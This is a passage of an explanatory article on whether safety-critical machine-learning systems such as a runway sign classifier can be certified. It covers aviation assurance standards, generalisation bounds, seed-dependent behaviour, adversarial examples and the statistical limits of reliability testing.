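# Can machine learning be certified as safe without a full understanding of deep learning?

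## What does certifying a safety-critical system involve, and what does machine learning change?

Certification is a formal decision by an independent body that a product meets stated safety requirements. Governments require it for many safety-critical products, meaning those whose failure could kill people, such as airliners and medical devices. In machine learning, a computer works out a program's behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Deep learning, the branch that uses large neural networks, now handles tasks that nobody has managed to program by hand, such as picking out a pedestrian or a runway sign in a camera image. The engineers who build these networks can measure how often the output is right, but they can rarely explain how a network arrives at it. Safety engineers and regulators disagree about whether an authority can justifiably certify a product that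 depends on such a network.

Assurance comes before the certification decision. It is the work of justifying confidence that a system will fail no more often than a stated limit. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) welcome the many methods that make AI more reliable, but point out that these methods don't provide assurance until someone can give good reasons for an upper bound on failures. The developer presents those reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

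### From hazard to certificate

Civil aviation is a good example because it has detailed written rules for this work and an excellent safety record. One of its safety-critical systems is the airliner software that reads the pilot's controls and the aircraft's sensors and moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down.

Certifying a safety-critical system starts with hazard analysis. Engineers ask what would happen if any of the system's outputs were late, wrong or missing. A wrong elevator command at low altitude, for example, could fly an aircraft into the ground. Engineers also look for hazards caused by interactions between parts that each work exactly as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby say such interactions contributed to the crashes involving MCAS, a Boeing 737 MAX function that automatically pushed the nose down.

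Next, the engineers grade each failure by its effect. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has five classes, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be.

| Effect of the failure | Class | Limit per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Catastrophic | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
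| Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Hazardous | about 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Major | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra work for the crew | Minor | about 1 in 1,000 | D |
| None | No safety effect | no limit | E |

The last column gives the level of rigour that the developers must apply. According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017), the level depends on how severe a failure would be and determines what the developers must do at every stage from requirements to testing. The elevator software gets level A because its failure could destroy the aircraft.

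A design assurance level is not a measured failure rate. Engineers can calculate failure rates for pumps or cables from records of how often such parts break. Software fails when a combination of events triggers a design mistake, rather than by wearing out, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that these combinations are seldom obvious. A program that handles one input correctly may fail on a similar one, whereas a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all its states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The agency instead accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

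For the elevator software, the hazard analysis might lead to a requirement that the software never command more than five degrees of nose-down elevator above 250 knots (the figures are invented). Designers break this down into low-level requirements that specify which airspeed sensor to use, how often the software should read it, and what should happen when two sensors disagree. A programmer then writes a few lines of code for each. DO-178C, the software standard that both the FAA and its European counterpart EASA accept, requires traceability in both directions. According to Mobility Engineering, developers must be able to trace each high-level requirement down to source code and trace the code back up. The developer has to account for any line that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

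Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, defines correctness in logical terms. Let ψ describe the conditions in which a program S starts, and φ the result that the requirements demand. S is correct if, whenever it starts in a state where ψ holds, it finishes in a state where φ holds. Anyone who can write φ down can also say what counts as wrong behaviour, and so can test for it. Goodloe calls a specification this precise "actionable".

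Testers then run cases drawn from the requirements and measure how much of the code those cases exercised. Suppose the code contains the decision "airspeed above the limit and flaps retracted". At level A, the decision and each of its two conditions must come out true in some test and false in another, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Code that no test reaches points to a missing requirement or to a function that nobody intended. Coding rules, which commonly forbid recursion, help keep programs simple enough to check.

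All of this becomes evidence in an argument. The top claim might be that the software will not cause a dangerous pitch movement. It rests on narrower claims that the hazard analysis was thorough, that the requirements rule out each hazard, and that the code meets the requirements and adds no harmful behavior. Review records, traces and test results support these narrower claims. The argument behind DO-178C is largely implicit, but NASA wrote it out in full in a project named Explicate '78, which the FAA published.

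The authority then decides whether the applicant has shown compliance. The FAA regards meeting the limits in the table as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence". A single fault, however improbable, must also not cause a catastrophic failure.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The strictest limit in the table goes back to the Concorde programme of the 1960s. According to the FAA's history of it, the British authority took severe accidents to happen about once in a million flight hours and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems accounted for a tenth of them. That left systems a budget of one accident in ten million hours. The authority then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

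10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

This figure, widely quoted in safety engineering, comes from a rough estimate and a round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft developed using it, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that this requirement, strict as it looks, does not seem unreasonable for a whole fleet. They give a probability of about 0.1 that a system failing at this rate will fail at least once among 1,000 aircraft in 30 years. Their figure corresponds to about 100 million flight hours, or a little over nine hours a day for each aircraft. An airliner also has many critical systems. If a hundred of them each failed at the maximum allowed rate, the fleet would have ten catastrophic failures on average over the same period.

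They also note that the target at the time excluded software faults, and they thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk. But no test programme could run long enough to observe so low a failure rate, so the authority cannot directly measure whether the elevator software meets the one-in-a-billion limit. It relies mainly on the level A process having left few or no faults that could cause a failure. Anything that disables part of that process also removes some of the reason to believe the software meets the target.

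### How engineers train a neural network

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses neural networks to recognise airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The system draws a box around each sign and names its type.

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer's output encodes the answer. Dmitriev and colleagues used one network built around 19 layers and another built around 50, and a network of the larger size has tens of millions of weights. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers but not the weights, which determine what a network with that arrangement does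 with an image.

Training finds the weights. They start from some base values, so the network's first answers are useless. The computer runs the network on an image labeled with the right answer and calculates the error. An algorithm then determines whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many passes through thousands of images, the errors become small. In the systems that aviation authorities are considering, the developer then freezes the weights so that the network no longer changes.

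A network can fit its training images and still fail on others, so low error on the training images proves little. Generalisation is how well a trained network performs on inputs it was not trained on, and developers estimate it with a test set of images kept out of training. One of the two networks reached an average precision of 100% on its test set, but the images came from a flight simulator. The score is evidence of how the network would perform on more images from the same simulator, but little evidence of how it would perform on images from a real camera with rain on the lens. Engineers call such a difference between the inputs encountered in use and those used in training and testing a distribution shift.

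Developers limit the problem by stating an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. This domain can be narrow. The data requirements for the sign classifier cover only three American airports, four kinds of weather, the hours from dawn to dusk, and signs between 10 and 16 metres away.

A network can also fail on inputs well inside its domain. Robustness is the degree to which its output stays correct when something disturbs the input, and image classifiers have changed their answers after alterations too small for a person to notice. Goodloe gives a common formal definition, in which a network N is robust around an image x₀, within a distance δ, if every image x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ gets the same label, N(x) = N(x₀). This is one of the few properties of a network that engineers know how to specify exactly. It is a modest property, because a network that gives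 x₀ and every image within δ of it the same wrong label still satisfies the definition.

### What training breaks

Hazard analysis carries over to learned components with little change, because it deals with a failure's effects, not its mechanism. Dmitriev and colleagues assign the sign classifier level D if it only informs the pilot, level C if it can trigger a warning or the brakes, and level B or A if it helps steer an aircraft that taxis by itself. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) grades the possible errors of a small network that identifies lamps by their electrical behaviour. Confusing two colours of lamp has no safety effect, but mistaking another device for a lamp could start a fire, which the paper classes as catastrophic.

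The first difficulty comes at the next step, writing the requirements. A developer can require that the network recognise signs and state how often it must do so, but nobody knows how to write the rule that determines which patterns of pixels are signs. Goodloe gives the example of a classifier for pictures of birds. The developer may have many gigabytes of examples, but it is unclear how to write a specification of a hummingbird. In practice, the data set takes the place of the missing detail. Dmitriev and colleagues treat it as part of the software requirements and tag the image files, so that a reviewer can trace a written requirement for foggy scenes to the foggy images.

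The trace stops at the network's weights. A reviewer can point to the line of elevator software that enforces the five-degree limit, but no weight in the network corresponds to "foggy" or to "holding-position sign". A great many weights each contribute a little to every answer. The program that runs the network is short, and a reviewer can read and trace it as usual, but it only multiplies and adds, and it would run a dangerous set of weights in the same way as a good one.

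*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, argues that trained networks are hard to certify because their logic comes from correlations in the data and not from requirements that a person wrote. A reviewer who repeats a test and gets the same answer therefore still does not know what the network will do with a different image. The three insist that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Some other accounts do blame randomness. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), for example, argues that DO-178C presupposes deterministic behaviour, the same output for the same input, and that a trained network does not provide it, which is hard to accept for a network with frozen weights.

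Coverage measurement, which exposes untested or unintended functions in ordinary code, also fails for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input exercises every unit of a network to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage. They add that developers train a network on powerful computers and then move it to an aircraft's small processors, where it may behave slightly differently.

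The aviation industry has found this problem in its own standards. In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee with members from industry, authorities and universities. The committee's gap analysis was published in April 2021 as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988) and EUROCAE's *ER-022*. The committee reviewed the existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems to establish, in SAE International's words, "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used".

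The committee's later presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), summarises the gap in three contrasts. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge, written down as requirements and models, while machine learning starts from data. People design conventional software for others to read and audit, but nobody can directly understand the complex design of a trained model. Source code traces to functional requirements, but the low-level design that the machine produces does not. Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from the 2021 document, including gaps in the training data and unintended behaviour that the usual checks detect poorly.

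The committee concluded that traditional development assurance is not enough on its own for such systems, but it did not rule out certifying them. It wrote the analysis as groundwork for a new standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still in draft in mid-2026.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that sufficient confidence in a critical system requires a near-complete understanding of how it works. They hold that trained networks do not permit this understanding, so designers should trust them as little as they can. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe another approach, called learning assurance. Its proponents argue that planned controls on data, training and verification can show that a learned component is fit for its purpose, even if nobody can interpret its weights.

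## What can be predicted about a trained network before it is used?

Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a near-complete understanding of a critical system, but understanding a neural network can mean any of three things. One is a theory of training, which would predict a network's properties, such as its error rate, from its layout, its data and the way engineers trained it. Another is knowledge of mechanism, or how a particular network gets from its input to its answer. The third is knowledge of behaviour, or what the network outputs over a stated set of inputs, regardless of why. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, liken such levels of study to physics, biology and psychology. They also point out that engineers can record every weight and every step of training, so the obstacle to understanding a network is its complexity rather than hidden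 information.

A safety claim is about behaviour. For example, a developer might claim that a runway sign classifier, used within its operational design domain, will wrongly trigger the brakes no more than once in 100,000 hours. Whether that is true does not depend on what the network's weights mean. If a device had only a few possible inputs, an engineer could settle such a claim by trying them all, without any theory or knowledge of the mechanism. This is impossible for images, because even a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions. Testers can try only a tiny sample, so they need a reason to believe that the network will do as well on the rest. A theory of training or knowledge of the mechanism helps a safety case insofar as it supplies that reason.

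### Generalisation bounds

Statistical methods can give a generalisation bound, which is a proved upper limit on a trained network's error rate on new inputs. The proof assumes that the new inputs come independently from the same source as the data used to calculate the bound. This assumption fails under distribution shift.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a general formula. If every answer counts as simply right or wrong, it becomes:

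R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

Here h is the trained network, R̂(h) is the share of the n training examples it gets wrong, and R(h) is the share of new inputs it would get wrong. P(h) is a weight someone assigned to this network before seeing the data, and the weights of all possible networks add up to no more than 1. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence.

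The term with P(h) accounts for the network having been chosen from many candidates. It would be surprising if one person correctly guessed ten coin tosses in a row, but if a thousand people try, at least one of them is more likely than not to succeed by luck. Training picks one network from an enormous number of candidates, so a low training error might also be luck. The less weight the chosen network had in advance, the more the formula adds to its training error.

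One way to assign the weights P(h) is by file size, giving more weight to networks that compress well. If a network compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has an error rate at most 24 percentage points above its training error. For a network with 1.65 million parameters, stored uncompressed at 32 bits each, the margin is about 1,900 points. Researchers call a bound like this vacuous, because it is true but useless when no error rate can exceed 100%.

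Older bounds included a penalty for the capacity of the whole set of networks that training could have chosen from, and the penalty was the same whichever network it chose. Capacity is roughly how flexibly the set's members can fit arbitrary data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that low capacity gives a guarantee for every member of the set at once. This justified the standard advice to keep models simple, but modern networks have far too much capacity for the guarantee to apply. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, bounds of this kind are already vacuous for a network with 72 units in its first layer, according to Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. There was still hope that training might only ever reach a small and simple part of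 the set.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this hope was mistaken. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs and trucks, and replaced the label of every training picture with a random one, so that a truck might be labelled "frog". They then trained the same networks with the same settings as with the true labels.

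One network with 1.65 million weights learned all 50,000 random labels, but it got only 9.78% of the test pictures right, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network again scored 100% on its training pictures, but it got 85.75% of the test pictures right. Another network learned 95.2% of the random labels on more than a million photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Networks also learned to label pictures made of random pixels.

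A bound based on capacity has the same value for both runs, because the network, training algorithm and number of pictures are the same. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 points. A valid bound has to allow for a gap that large, so it can't guarantee a smaller gap for the true labels, where it was only 14 points. Training also isn't limited to simple networks, since it evidently can reach ones that have memorised noise.

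More refined measures had the same problem. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of networks can fit random labels, and these networks can fit them so well that it is nearly at its maximum. Uniform stability measures how much the result of training depends on any single example, but it does not depend on what the labels are. Zhang and colleagues also could not attribute the network's test accuracy to regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions. Switching off the two techniques they varied lowered test accuracy by only about three points.

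The experiment removed the accepted explanation of why networks generalise, along with any guarantee that rested on it, but it didn't refute a theorem. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the conditions of the classical results don't hold for these networks, and a network without a guarantee can still generalise well.

### How low the guaranteed error rates go

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy calculated what they believed were the first non-vacuous error bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They reasoned that if many settings of the weights near the trained ones work almost as well, training did not have to choose the weights precisely, so the bound needs a smaller allowance for that choice. They searched for a broad distribution of such settings and bounded the average error of a network whose weights are drawn at random from it. On a two-class version of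 MNIST, their upper bounds on the error ranged from 16% to 22%, while an ordinary statistical bound calculated from held-out images was about 3%.

Researchers have since extended such bounds to much larger networks, including the large language model LLaMA 2. Than and Phan (2025) describe this work in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* and note that many of the bounds cover only a randomised network, which a developer wouldn't normally install in a product.

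*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the tightest current bounds on a trained network's error. In the last layer before the answer, the network has turned each picture into a list of numbers. A simple classifier gives a new picture the most common label among its nearest neighbours in that layer. Göring and colleagues measure how often this classifier is wrong on held-out pictures, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network's answers change when they retrain it without part of the data. Each measurement gives an upper limit, and the sum of the three limits is a bound on the network's error.

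As a shortcut, they also took a network that others had trained on different pictures, kept its weights fixed and put the simple classifier on top. Only the simple classifier's own error then matters, and the bound applies to that classifier.

| Pictures | What the bound covers | Measured error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | Network trained for the task | 0.6% | 2.6% |
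| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Network trained for the task | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Network trained for the task | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Simple classifier on a pretrained network | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Simple classifier on a pretrained network | 20.9% | 23.1% |

This is great progress since 2017, but these limits are still far looser than those in aviation. Suppose the sign classifier had the lowest limit in the table, 1.4%, and classified one image per second. The guarantee would allow 50 errors an hour. If only one error in a thousand led to a failure, because the system compares several images before it acts, that would still allow a failure every 20 hours. The aviation limit for a classifier that can trigger the brakes is about one failure in 100,000 hours.

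Much of this gap comes from the amount of data, so better networks would not close it. With 10,000 held-out pictures, the formula behind the 1.4% figure can't give a limit below about 0.14%, even for a classifier that gets them all right. Göring and colleagues also acknowledge that the mathematics is close to that of ordinary testing. They measure errors on fresh examples and add a margin for chance. A developer with plenty of fresh test data loses little by skipping the theory and just counting the errors.

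Distribution shift is also a problem. Göring and colleagues report a limit of 43.0% for ImageNet-V2, a separately collected set of pictures in the same categories, but they needed labelled pictures from that set to calculate it. A developer who doesn't know what shift is coming can't calculate such a limit in advance. Göring and colleagues also warn that their guarantee doesn't cover robustness or the overall safety of a deployed system, and that the main risk is over-trust.

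### Networks with equal scores that behave differently

Even a reliable figure for a network's average error can leave much about its behavior unknown, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that determines the starting weights and other chance details of training.

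The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. D'Amour and colleagues then tested them on pictures with heavy artificial damage. Pixelation lowered average accuracy to 19.7% and raised the standard deviation to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did little to predict its accuracy on damaged ones.

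Distribution shift causes the drop in the average. The growth in the spread is a separate problem, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. The same training data can produce many networks that score equally well on the test but differ in ways the test can't detect. Chance determines which of them the developer gets.

The same thing happened with a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions that differed only in their random starting weights at the last stage of training, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on these photographs than on the standard test set. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one. A hospital that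 bought the new camera could not have told from the original test results which version it had.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that equally accurate medical models can rate the same patient as low, medium or high risk, which can lead to different treatment. It also finds that such conflicts are less common between models with more capacity, where this improves accuracy, and between groups of models that decline to answer when their members disagree. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) finds that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to show that one medical imaging model is better than another.

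Evidence about one trained network therefore doesn't automatically apply to another from the same process. If the sign classifier is retrained with the same data and settings, it may behave differently in fog even if its test score is the same. A certification authority could solve part of this problem by approving only one set of frozen weights. It would still need to test those weights in fog, because the overall score doesn't show how they will behave there.

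### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Training calculates how to adjust the weights to reduce the network's error. An attacker can easily use the same calculation to adjust an image's pixels so that the error increases, while leaving the weights fixed. Thousands of these changes, each too small to notice, can together change the label the network gives the image.

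A high test score does not protect against this. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST to an average accuracy of 99.47%. For 100 test pictures, they used a program to look for a proof that changing the pixel values by up to a given amount each could not alter the network's answer.

| Largest change to each pixel value | Average share of pictures with a proof | Standard deviation between networks |
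|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The ten networks differed only in their random seed, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.057 points. So networks with almost the same test accuracy differed greatly in how much robustness the program could prove. The figures somewhat understate real robustness, since the program stopped after five minutes and a missing proof doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. Some of the spread may also reflect how hard each network is to analyse.

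Choosing the network with the best result does not reliably solve the problem. Le and Cao split the 100 pictures in half and compared the networks' results on each half. For MNIST, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, but for photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation between results on the two halves was as low as 0.31.

How much adversarial examples matter for safety depends on whether someone is trying to cause a failure. Rain and sensor noise are unlikely to produce the worst possible combination of pixel shifts, so a network with many adversarial examples close to ordinary inputs may still fail rarely in ordinary use. If an attacker picks the inputs, a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs is no longer relevant.

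### Regularities that predict average performance

There is also strong evidence that networks are predictable. The best-known example is the scaling laws, which relate a network's test loss to the resources that went into it. The loss is a numerical measure of error averaged over many inputs. For networks of the same general design, it falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computation. For the number of weights N, when nothing else holds the network back, the law has the form

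L(N) = c × N^(−α)

where c and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. If α were 0.1, for instance, a network with ten times as many weights would have a loss about 21% lower. Developers can fit the curve to small networks and predict the loss of a large one before they pay for it.

Simon and colleagues describe other regularities involving the step size, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In a simple form of training that uses all the data at every step, the curvature of the error surface typically rises until it reaches about 2 divided by the step size, and then stays near that value. Researchers can largely explain why it stops there. On a more sharply curved surface, each step would overshoot further than the last. Another result shows how to adjust the step size as a network gets wider, so that engineers can tune it on a narrow network, which is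 cheaper to train, and reuse it on a wide one.

None of these predictions requires knowing what a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues compare them to the laws of Boyle and Ohm, which scientists found by measurement and explained only later. The comparison is a fair argument against demanding a full theory before trusting any prediction, because engineers can use a regularity they can't derive as long as they know where it holds.

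Larger networks also do better on unusual inputs and agree with each other more. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with a bigger network that had first trained on a much larger collection of pictures. It averaged 55.5% accuracy on pixelated pictures, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network. Two copies of the bigger network disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 16.0% for two copies of the smaller one. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that large networks tend to form similar internal representations even when their designs and training data differ, although how similar they appear depends on the measure used.

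These laws describe averages, which is a problem for a safety claim. Suppose a dangerous mistake adds 10 units to the loss on one input in a million. That adds only 0.00001 to the average loss, so a developer could make such mistakes a thousand times rarer and the loss curve would look the same. A scaling law fitted to average loss therefore can't, on its own, show whether a network meets a limit on rare failures.

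The experiments with different seeds support the same conclusion. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had similar average performance but did not do equally well on pixelated pictures, so average performance did not determine behaviour on unusual inputs. Using a bigger network did not remove the problem. On pictures with severely altered contrast, the standard deviation between copies was 1.9 points for the bigger network and 0.8 for the smaller one, even though the bigger one was far more accurate on average. A separate law for rare failures might still exist, but a developer would have to establish it by measuring those failures.

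### How far the theory has come

Researchers disagree about how much of the 2016 puzzle remains unsolved. Wilson argues that deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because ordinary models can show the same behaviour. For example, a 150th-degree polynomial whose higher powers are penalised more heavily can fit pure noise perfectly, but it will find a simple curve if the data follow one. Wilson attributes this behaviour to the combination of a flexible model and a preference for simple solutions, which formulas like the one above reward. He still lists how networks learn useful representations among deep learning's open questions.

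Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the appeal to simplicity. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation. A model's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. The family of curves sin(αx) seems simple because it has only one adjustable number, yet it has infinite capacity.

This objection is compatible with Wilson's formula, which holds for any preference someone fixes in advance, simple or not. A low bound shows that training found a network with low training error and a high prior weight, but it doesn't explain why training on real photographs so often finds one.

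Researchers have had mixed results in looking for a property of trained networks that reliably goes with good generalisation. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, report that small changes to training, such as a different step size, can greatly alter many proposed measures while barely affecting the network's performance. Göring and colleagues found more encouraging evidence by adding a training penalty that pushed pictures of the same class apart inside the network. The networks still learned their training pictures almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new pictures fell sharply towards the level of guessing. This suggests that grouping similar pictures together helps a network generalise, though Göring and colleagues still don't know why ordinary training produces such groups.

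The most confident recent statement comes from Simon and colleagues, fourteen researchers who argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way. Even they call present understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in everyday practice. For example, nobody can yet derive the exponents of the scaling laws in advance for realistic networks. They answer the objection that able people have tried for decades without success by arguing that large networks are a recent object of study, that far more researchers now work on them, and that other sciences also took decades. They expect progress on ten major open problems within about ten years. Knowledge of mechanism is also at an early stage, and they describe reverse-engineering of trained networks as still largely qualitative.

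Success on these terms would not settle the question of certification. Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory favours accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous limits on the worst case. They hope it will provide foundations for work on AI safety, and a theory that explained why a network groups some inputs together might help engineers foresee where it will fail. But a safety case for an aircraft has to put a limit on rare failures, and the theory's main results so far do not address these.

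People who have to approve systems now can't wait for a full understanding of deep learning. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a group mostly from the US Department of Defense and the research organisation MITRE writes that there is "typically no formal theory to guarantee behavior" of modern machine learning models. The group proposes extensive validation across many scenarios, including rare and hostile ones.

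## How much safety can testing alone demonstrate?

Testing is an attractive way to assess neural networks because the tester doesn't need to know how they work. The tester runs the system, counts the failures and calculates how often it is likely to fail. The same calculation applies to elevator software that someone has read line by line and to a sign classifier that nobody can interpret. However, this approach takes a lot of testing.

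### The 3/T rule

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which shrinks as λ grows. After a failure-free test, the testers can therefore rule out any rate so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't rule out is given by

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T.

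At 95% confidence, T failure-free hours of testing support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. At 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/T. For a system that acts only on separate occasions, such as an emergency shutdown, N failure-free uses support a limit of about 3/N failures per use at 95% confidence.

Applied to the limits that aviation sets for different classes of failure, the rule gives these test times:

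| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit, day and night | 1,000 units at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Car makers use the same formula with kilometres in place of hours. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in ISO 21448, an international standard for driver assistance and automated driving. The standard's example is automatic emergency braking, where one hazard is that the car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it. If the accepted rate were once per million kilometres (an invented figure), the test car would have to drive three million kilometres without braking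 wrongly. If it brakes wrongly even once, it fails the test, and the developers can't make up for it by driving further, because extra chances to pass would let too many bad systems through.

The rule also often rejects good systems. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of getting through the test without a failure.

### An observer with no prior knowledge

Littlewood and Strigini asked a slightly different question in 1993, namely how likely a system is to survive the next stretch of use. They answered it with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about an unknown quantity and updates it with data. Their observer has no prior knowledge and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ failure-free hours, the updated belief gives the rate λ a weight of t₀e^(−λt₀). A system with that rate survives a further t hours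 with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over all possible rates gives

P(survives t more hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance that the system will run another ten hours without failure is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. The chance that it will run another 1,000 is one half. However long the system has run without failure, the observer can give only even odds that it will last as long again. Even odds of a billion further hours would therefore require observing a billion failure-free hours first, which would take about 114,000 years with one unit.

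Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the starting belief rather unrealistic. Betschinske and colleagues point out that it leads to the same test length as the 3/T rule, while another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, leads to a shorter one. The saving is about a third, which a car maker would welcome, but it makes no real difference to someone whose testing is short by a factor of 100,000.

A much stronger starting belief in the system's reliability would support a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion would rest mostly on the belief rather than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who sees 1,000 failure-free hours and concludes that the system has even odds of lasting a million hours. In their worked examples, the observer must have given it nearly even odds of doing so before the test began.

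### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait was 1.1 million years with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000.

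Littlewood and Strigini also examined two apparent ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they used, a program's failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. They explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less.

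The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

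Testers also cannot establish that versions fail independently to the degree they need. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Networks trained on similar data could easily share weaknesses that make them fail together.

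Running tests faster than real time helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, could be shown to meet the strictest target after about 16 months. A flight-control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, so running its tests at that speed would save little time.

### When the numbers are valid

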